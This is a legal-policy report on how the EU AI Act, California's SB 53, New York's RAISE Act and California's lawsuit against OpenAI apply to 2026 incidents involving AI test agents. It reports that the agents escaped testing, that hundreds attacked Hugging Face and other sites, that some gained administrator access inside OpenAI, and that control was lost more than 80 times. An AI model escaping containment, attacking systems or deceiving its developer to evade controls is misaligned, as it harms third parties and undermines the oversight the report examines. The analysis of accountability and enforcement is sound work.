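Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received a report on the wiki too, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He would not say when. The date matters because the agents had used the wiki in the spring, and a report filed only after the story broke would be hard to call prompt.

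A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and added that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also lists the wiki incident as unreported. Regnier's on-the-record statement is better evidence on that point, though both accounts could be true if OpenAI reported the wiki incident late.

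Soares and Euractiv both say the Act required a report on the RubyGems incident. The Commission confirmed that there was no report, but it is less certain that the incident was serious enough to require one. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Its drafters had finished products in mind, and the definition is a poor fit for agents roaming the internet during a test. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode doesn't fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

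The RubyGems incident is the stronger case for a duty to report, because the registry had to turn away new users for four days. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI read the duty narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported was the most serious of the three. Any provider benefits from a narrow reading, and regulators will learn little from incident reports if each company decides for itself which incidents to report.

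Timing is also a problem, because the incident happened in May, before the Commission's powers began on 2 August. The Commission could argue that the breach continued past that date for as long as OpenAI failed to report the incident. OpenAI might reply that it had not understood what its agents were doing. But the Act requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as report them, so poor record-keeping would be a weak defence.

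Fortune (2026) found no US law that required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, so the EU's rule was the only one likely to have required the company to tell a regulator about it. California has nevertheless sued OpenAI over the same events. On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models.

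### From informal talks to possible proceedings

The Commission took a harder tone in September. On the 11th, Regnier told the developers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

On 9 October the AI Office's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays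 the Euronews report.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. An EU-based victim would strengthen the Commission's case, because the Act addresses systemic risk in the EU. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the models itself.

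Both companies have replied. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If proceedings open in December, they will start about five months after the companies disclosed the July incidents.

### Whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing

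The Commission holds that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from its main training run to its retirement. The wording of Article 55 gives this some support, because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the threshold for systemic risk also gives some support, since it can arise before the model is finished. There is also a practical argument. A duty that began on the release date would come too late to prevent damage from a model that broke out of a test before then.

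The opposing view rests on the AI Act being a product law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described it to Soares as "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Most product law requires a carmaker to crash-test a car before selling it, but leaves accidents involving prototypes to other laws. But Gori said there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

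Two provisions strengthen the product-law reading. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. On a literal reading of that definition, an unreleased model is not yet a general-purpose AI model, so Article 55 would not apply to it.

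The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception probably does not help the Commission much when an agent accidentally escapes its test environment and breaks into a real company. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape is not a trial of that kind.

The disagreement is over whether the duties that arise during development apply independently or are only conditions for selling the model later. If they are conditions, a provider must show by the release date that it assessed the risks properly, and an escape during testing is evidence about that assessment but not itself a breach. If they apply independently, a developer can break the law with a model it never releases. A court could reasonably decide either way, because the text of the exemption supports the companies' reading and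 the purpose of Article 55 supports the Commission's.

The Commission might be able to avoid the question if a developer was testing a model it had already released in the EU, because the exemption for work before release would not apply. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship, but the Commission has declined to say which versions are available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. The Commission could also treat an unreleased version as a later stage of a model already on sale, if both came from the same main training run.

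Bloomberg's sources described another approach, which would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then judge how the company prepared for the test, which is easier to compare with a written standard than the behaviour of an agent that nobody instructed to attack anyone. Gori raises a similar question about the EU's product liability directive, which lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they never meant to lose control of the product. He asks whether that defence is enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the provider did to prevent the loss of control.

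Even if the Commission is right about the law, its strongest remedy does little here, because a model that is not on the market cannot be withdrawn from it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also say they have fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. Pandit suggests that regulators check whether companies are keeping their Code of Practice commitments, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident, and make clear which safeguards they could require. One possible safeguard is limiting a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem, which would address the cause of these incidents much more directly than a recall.

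### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had about 140 staff in June 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Stan put the unit responsible for evaluating models at 36 people in late July. With more than 30 companies answering the first round of requests, the unit had roughly one person per company. This may help explain why the Commission began with written questions, which require far fewer resources than evaluations.

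Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the means to use them quickly. He told Soares that the Commission must give the office political backing, resources and technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act".

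The Commission disagrees that it is short of tools. When journalists asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of frontier models, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The AI Office can also call on outside experts, including the scientific panel and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Cornelißen, ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both.

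Although ENISA's help makes the staff figures less alarming, Benifei's point still holds. ENISA can find out what a model is able to do, but Commission staff still have to read the replies, decide whether a provider was negligent and defend that decision against a company with far more lawyers and engineers. The first cases will also be the slowest, because the Commission has to settle basic questions about the Act's scope while it investigates.

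## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: civil penalties sought by the attorney general

A developer that breaks a testing duty in California or New York pays a penalty only if the state's attorney general sues and persuades a judge. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Earlier versions of both laws set limits ten times as high.

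### The four failures that California punishes

SB 53's penalties come from one short provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer is liable if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the law;
- makes a false or misleading statement of a kind that SB 53 forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
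- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

A developer can therefore break the law by leaving a required subject out of its framework. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside testers and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, states that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could perhaps meet the requirement on outside testers by writing that it uses none.

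The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its weights, and any catastrophic risk that materialises. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Late amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

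SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, according to a Politico report relayed in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Only the law's category for deception might have fitted, but the state would have had to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, as well as attacking another company, and that this showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

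OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in well but the German wiki poorly, because agents that fill a dormant public site with posts may never access anything confidential.

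For three of the four failures, the penalty clause does not mention intent or negligence. Only a false statement has a defence, which applies if the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. On its face, then, the clause makes a developer liable for skipping a promised test by oversight, and the oversight affects only the size of the penalty. The European Commission, by contrast, must show at least negligence before it can fine a provider.

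The clause applies only to developers with revenues above $500 million. Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce objected to this threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a smaller company can build a powerful and risky model. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group on frontier AI also advised against thresholds based on developer size. The legislature kept the threshold, but acknowledged in the act's findings that it might need to legislate further if smaller companies' models began to pose catastrophic risks.

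Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, though a company hacked by a model can report the developer to the state. SB 53 also overrides any city or county law from 2025 onwards that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### How a missed test becomes a violation

Skipping a test is not itself one of the four failures, so the attorney general can seek a penalty only if the developer also committed one of them. Suppose a developer releases a model without checking whether it can help someone make a pathogen. If the developer promised that check in its framework, it has failed to comply with the framework. If it also announced that it had followed the framework, it has probably made a false statement.

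The case is weaker if the developer says nothing. The transparency report that accompanies each new frontier model need only summarise assessments that the developer conducted, so a developer that conducted none could argue that its report is complete. The report must also describe other steps taken to fulfil the framework, but that requirement also covers only what the developer did. The attorney general would have to rely mainly on the breach of the framework.

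If the developer never promised the check in its framework and made no claims about it, there is probably no violation, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. If the developer promised the check only "where appropriate", the attorney general has to prove that it was appropriate for that model.

### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. For example, a developer's framework might promise three assessments before every release, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer might then release one model without doing any of them and state publicly that it followed its framework.

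If the court treats the release as a single failure to comply with the framework, the maximum penalty is $1 million. If each skipped assessment is a separate violation, the maximum is $3 million. The false statement is a different failure under the clause and could add another $1 million, for a total of up to $4 million.

The developer would point out that the clause penalizes failure to comply with the framework as a whole and doesn't mention individual promises. The attorney general would answer that each assessment guards against a different danger, and that the developer could have done any one without the others. Counting each skipped assessment as a separate violation seems the better reading, since otherwise a developer that had skipped one test could skip the rest without a further penalty.

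The penalty clause does not mention days, and legislators who want a daily penalty usually specify one, as New York's did for registration. A court could still in theory count each day as a separate violation. Three missing assessments over 90 days would then make 270 violations, with a maximum penalty of $270 million.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to the maximum, but the clause sets out no way to measure severity. An earlier draft had several tiers of penalty, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version leaves the judge to assess severity.

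### A rule that the developer writes and can rewrite

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, describes the law's demands as a low floor. He says a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it, but can change it as needed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project complains that developers write the standards for their own work and grade it themselves, and that they seem to abandon their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model.

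SB 53 does little to stop a developer from dropping a promised test that it finds too slow. The developer must publish a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to be a good one, and no official has to approve it.

The 30 days also leave unclear which version of a framework applies when a model is released. A developer might delete a test from its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday without running that test, and publish the new framework three weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published version binds the developer until it publishes another. That reading would be sensible, because the public could not otherwise know which rules applied on the day of release, but the statute does not state it explicitly.

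Anthropic supported SB 53 partly to counter this kind of retreat. It wrote to legislators that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Anthropic has since weakened a commitment of its own in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges it to reverse this "walk-back on pause commitments". A developer can make the same kind of change to the framework that binds it under SB 53, as long as it discloses the change to the public.

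### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

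OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had found no such autonomy in the model. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

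It is unclear whether courts should resolve ambiguities in a developer's framework for or against the developer. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the attorney general could ask them to do the same here. But courts also tend to read penalty laws narrowly, which would help the developer. Favouring the developer would give companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

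In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, and OpenAI describes it as going beyond legal requirements in places. The change matters legally because the penalty clause covers a developer's failure to comply with its "frontier AI framework". A departure from the Preparedness Framework alone may no longer be enough for a penalty, unless OpenAI also makes a misleading statement about it.

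The Midas Project's second set of allegations, made in September, concerns the new document. The document describes risk tiers from one to three for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, and lists harmful manipulation as a fourth category. OpenAI has since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times this year. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework, under which it did assess the models, remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements.

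The framework's wording gives OpenAI some good arguments. The company wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It promised to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but did not expressly promise to publish the tier. The framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area.

The missing tiers also look like a formality for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, rates all three versions "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the top level of the Preparedness Framework. These ratings show roughly how dangerous OpenAI considers the models, even without the tier numbers.

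Loss of control is the harder category for OpenAI to defend. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of it, but the new framework states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI made that estimate for Astra as part of an assessment of catastrophic risk, SB 53 required it to publish a summary and the results. If it made no estimate, it departed from its framework.

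OpenAI could reply that it covered the subject under other headings. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that none of the models reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which the new framework treats as part of loss of control. But the framework's tiers also concern a model's ability to deceive and to act without permission, so the self-improvement finding covers only part of loss of control. The framework calls the other parts exploratory, which makes the promise weaker, though it still applies.

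Even if the Midas Project is right on every point, the penalties would be small. Three releases would make three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or nine violations and $9 million if a court counted separately the three categories for which the framework sets tiers. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cited unfair-competition and nuisance law on its cover instead of SB 53.

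The allegations show that when developers have to publish their frameworks, outsiders can find possible violations without a leak or special access. The Midas Project found the missing tiers by comparing public documents, though that comparison could not have shown whether OpenAI ran the tests it reported.

### New York's penalties and its oversight office

New York's attorney general will be able to sue over the same four failures as California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million "per subsequent violation". The bill does not specify whether a violation is "subsequent" whenever it follows another, or only if a court has already penalised the developer.

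In the example of the three skipped assessments and the false statement, New York's maximum penalty is $10 million if the four violations count in sequence ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three), compared with $4 million in California. If the higher limit applies only after an earlier judgment, New York's maximum is also $4 million. Both states could penalise the same release, because the RAISE Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

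New York's wording on the framework is slightly stricter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The stricter wording would help New York's attorney general challenge a framework that mentions every subject but says almost nothing about any of them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical, which is true in most respects.

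New York also sets a much shorter deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, at 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Both states require developers to alert the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

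The more important difference is New York's new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can pass incident reports and confidential risk summaries to the attorney general, but its own power to impose penalties covers registration, not skipped tests or false safety claims. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a large developer's disclosure statement to name its main owners and its contacts for regulators, and the developer must renew the statement at least every two years.

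After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it. A full year without registration would cost $365,000, plus any fees owed. The attorney general may be able to seek a further penalty. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets the Act as letting the attorney general penalise a missing disclosure statement, by up to $1 million for a first violation.

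| Duty of a large developer | California | New York from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Attorney general sues | Attorney general sues |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Attorney general sues | Attorney general sues |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | Attorney general sues | Attorney general sues |
| Report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | New office receives reports; attorney general sues |
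| Register and pay fees | No such duty | New office imposes penalties |

New York also gives smaller developers some of these duties without a penalty for violating them. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the Act forbids all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk but does not provide for enforcing that ban against all of them. The attorney general can sue only large developers.

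Large developers will pay for the office through fees that cover all the costs of administering the Act. These fees protect the office from budget cuts better than an ordinary appropriation would, and California's law does not provide for them. In making rules, the office may consider requiring developers to provide information after a critical safety incident or to send it their frameworks directly. A developer that ignored such a rule would probably be liable for failing to send a required document, though it could argue that the penalty clause covers only documents that the Act itself requires. Only the legislature, not the office, can change the penalties.

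### How the caps fell

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, tied penalties to the cost of training the model. If a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. Because the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum would have been at least about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

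SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, damages and punitive damages. It would have required independent audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. But it was milder than SB 53 in one respect. Its largest penalties required harm or an imminent threat, whereas under SB 53 a developer can owe a civil penalty for skipping a test even if no one was harmed.

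Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it applied strict standards regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. He did not object to penalties in principle, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

After his SB 1047 failed, state senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to require public disclosure from the largest AI companies, according to his announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The maximum penalty was then $10 million. Amendments in early September cut this to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

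The committee's analysis describes the changes as an effort to address opponents' concerns, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to the lower cap, calling $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error. They asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and that the state pursue only material failures. The legislature did not grant the correction period.

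Their objection has some merit when a report arrives a day late, but the penalty already depended on severity, so a judge could award a small sum for a small mistake under either cap. Lowering the cap from $10 million to $1 million mainly helps developers whose violations are serious enough to deserve more than $1 million. The industry could respond that a high cap also gives the attorney general leverage in settlement talks over minor errors, because a cautious company may pay to avoid risking a large award.

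New York's maximum penalties also fell. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These equal 10% and 30% of $100 million, the training cost above which the original Act applied, so its drafters may have adapted them from SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 reduced the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

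The main argument for the New York changes was consistency with California. Morrison Foerster expects the changes to make compliance easier for developers that operate in both states. Consistency explains why New York would copy California's definitions and documents, but it is a weaker reason to cut the penalties, because a developer can follow the same rules in both states even if the fines differ. New York also faced federal pressure, as President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed the original Act.

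The 2026 incidents have shifted the debate in California toward stricter rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener regards the choice of a narrower law as a mistake. On 7 December, legislators introduced several stricter bills. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that reviewed SB 53, introduced one of them, AB 1, with the Assembly's speaker as co-author. In *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AB 1 would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

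### Whistleblowers

A developer's employees may be the only people who know that it skipped a test or misreported a result. SB 53 therefore bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover legal fees.

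The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover an engineer on a product team who happens to see that a test never ran, or contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill in its final weeks. According to the committee's analysis, this leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. They are often best placed to notice a gap between what a developer tested and what it published. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that these late changes weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

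The law also limits protection to employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, watchdog groups or New York's regulators.

"Illusion" may be too strong a word, because California already had a general whistleblower law. It protects employees in any industry who report to certain bodies what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety policy might have broken no law, so an employee who reported it might have had no protection. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer not to follow its framework, so the general law should now also protect the engineer on the product team who reports a violation to one of those bodies. The industry groups cited the general law to argue that special rules for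 AI were unnecessary, but employees who see a danger that breaks no rule still need SB 53's own provision.

New York's amendments went further and deleted the Act's whole section on whistleblower protection, as Cooley notes. That section had covered employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the attorney general. New York will have higher penalties than California for repeated violations and a dedicated office to receive reports, but the Act will not protect the people most likely to know that a report is false.

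## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court under two general state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law. The cover of the complaint does not cite SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

### From the investigation to the suit

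California Attorney General Rob Bonta had leverage over OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. According to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 after it accepted a binding security agreement, which required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. He announced a formal investigation of the attack in early September 2026.

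On 30 September, California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). SB 53 gives him no subpoena power, so he had to use his office's general investigative powers.

According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI's response to his office contained little beyond publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

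The European Commission can fine a provider just for giving it an incomplete answer, whereas a company that responds incompletely to a subpoena in California usually risks little until a judge orders it to comply. Suing gave Bonta a second way to get the documents, because each side in a lawsuit can demand records from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

### What the state alleges

Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The company removes safeguards from its models during training and experiments, and he alleges that it did so in a test environment with exploitable flaws. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. In another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

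About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, carrying out some 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception. The company had assured the public that it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but he alleges that it never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for.

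### Why the suit does not rely on SB 53

The complaint's cover cites only section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which is the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, although that law appears to punish a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Xinhua and Headwaters Wire describe no other claims. SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice, but neither account mentions such an argument.

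Bonta probably had several reasons for not listing SB 53 on the cover. The law's duty to report incidents apparently did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. Its duty to follow a framework also fits the case poorly, because Bonta's allegation concerns the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had designated a different document as its SB 53 framework by the time of the attack.

The remedy may have mattered more than either of these. Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and SB 53's penalty clause provides for monetary penalties but does not mention such orders. He may also have preferred not to make this case the first test of a new statute. He could ask the court's permission to add an SB 53 claim later if the documents support one.

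### Unfair competition

The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state has to prove only one of the three.

"Fraudulent" has a weaker meaning here than in criminal law. The attorney general has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money by believing it. Because SB 53 has a good-faith defence, the older law is stricter on misleading safety claims.

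The meaning of "unfair" is less settled. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its benefits, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy expressed in a specific law. Under the first approach, the judge would have to decide how much risk to outsiders an AI company may accept to run a useful test. The second would help the state if the judge accepted SB 53 as a statement of public policy on catastrophic risk, even though OpenAI may not have broken that law.

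To prove an "unlawful" practice, the state has to show that OpenAI broke another law. California's computer crime statute is an obvious candidate, but it generally punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing. The state could also cite the public nuisance itself as the violation.

If the state wins, the judge can forbid the practice, order OpenAI to return money obtained through it, and impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Bonta is also asking for any profits OpenAI made from the violations. Those profits will be hard to calculate because a failed security test doesn't generate revenue. The state would have to tie them to something OpenAI sold, for instance by showing that customers paid for its products because they believed its safety claims.

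Anyone who intentionally violates an injunction under this law can owe a separate penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a new one. A violation that lasted a full year could therefore bring about $2.2 million in penalties, which is trivial for OpenAI. The company would probably worry more about the judge's power to hold it in contempt.

### Public nuisance

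Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road or clean air. The state has to prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI caused or helped create it.

California Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) states that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state fears for power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions.

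The damage so far is much smaller than that. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The state needs to show an injury to the public, and an attack on one company's servers looks like an injury to that company, so the state will have to rely heavily on the risk of further attacks. The 80 incidents help show that risk. A court can act against a nuisance before it does damage, but it will want good evidence that the damage is likely.

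California courts have extended nuisance law to dangerous products before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the paint. The appeals court limited the order to older homes, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

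The paint case helps Bonta because liability depended on what the companies knew, and he can quote years of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. But the paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI controls its test environments and says it has already tightened them. If a judge agrees that the danger has passed, there may be little left to abate.

A payment for abatement has no fixed cap because it depends on the cost of removing a continuing hazard. In this case, the work might include outside audits of OpenAI's test environments or repairs to systems that its agents compromised. The complaint's cover lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief", although Barmann writes that the state is seeking monetary damages, which would compensate victims for past losses.

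### How the penalties add up

The Unfair Competition Law allows a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's $1 million cap for a single violation. Bonta has sued both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and wants penalties from each. If both were liable for every violation, 200 violations would be enough.

The total therefore depends almost entirely on what the judge counts. The table applies the maximum penalty to four possible units. The numbers in the first three rows come from the allegations, and the one million people in the last row is a made-up figure for illustration.

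| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum, one defendant | Maximum, both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| Each hostile action by an agent | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| Each Californian who received a misleading safety claim | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

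Treating each of the 17,600 hostile actions as a separate violation seems hard to justify, because they all followed from a few decisions about how to run one test. Counting incidents better fits the claim that OpenAI's testing was unfair, but the resulting penalty would be very small for the company. The maximum under SB 53 would be far higher, at $80 million, if each of the 80 incidents were a separate failure to follow a framework.

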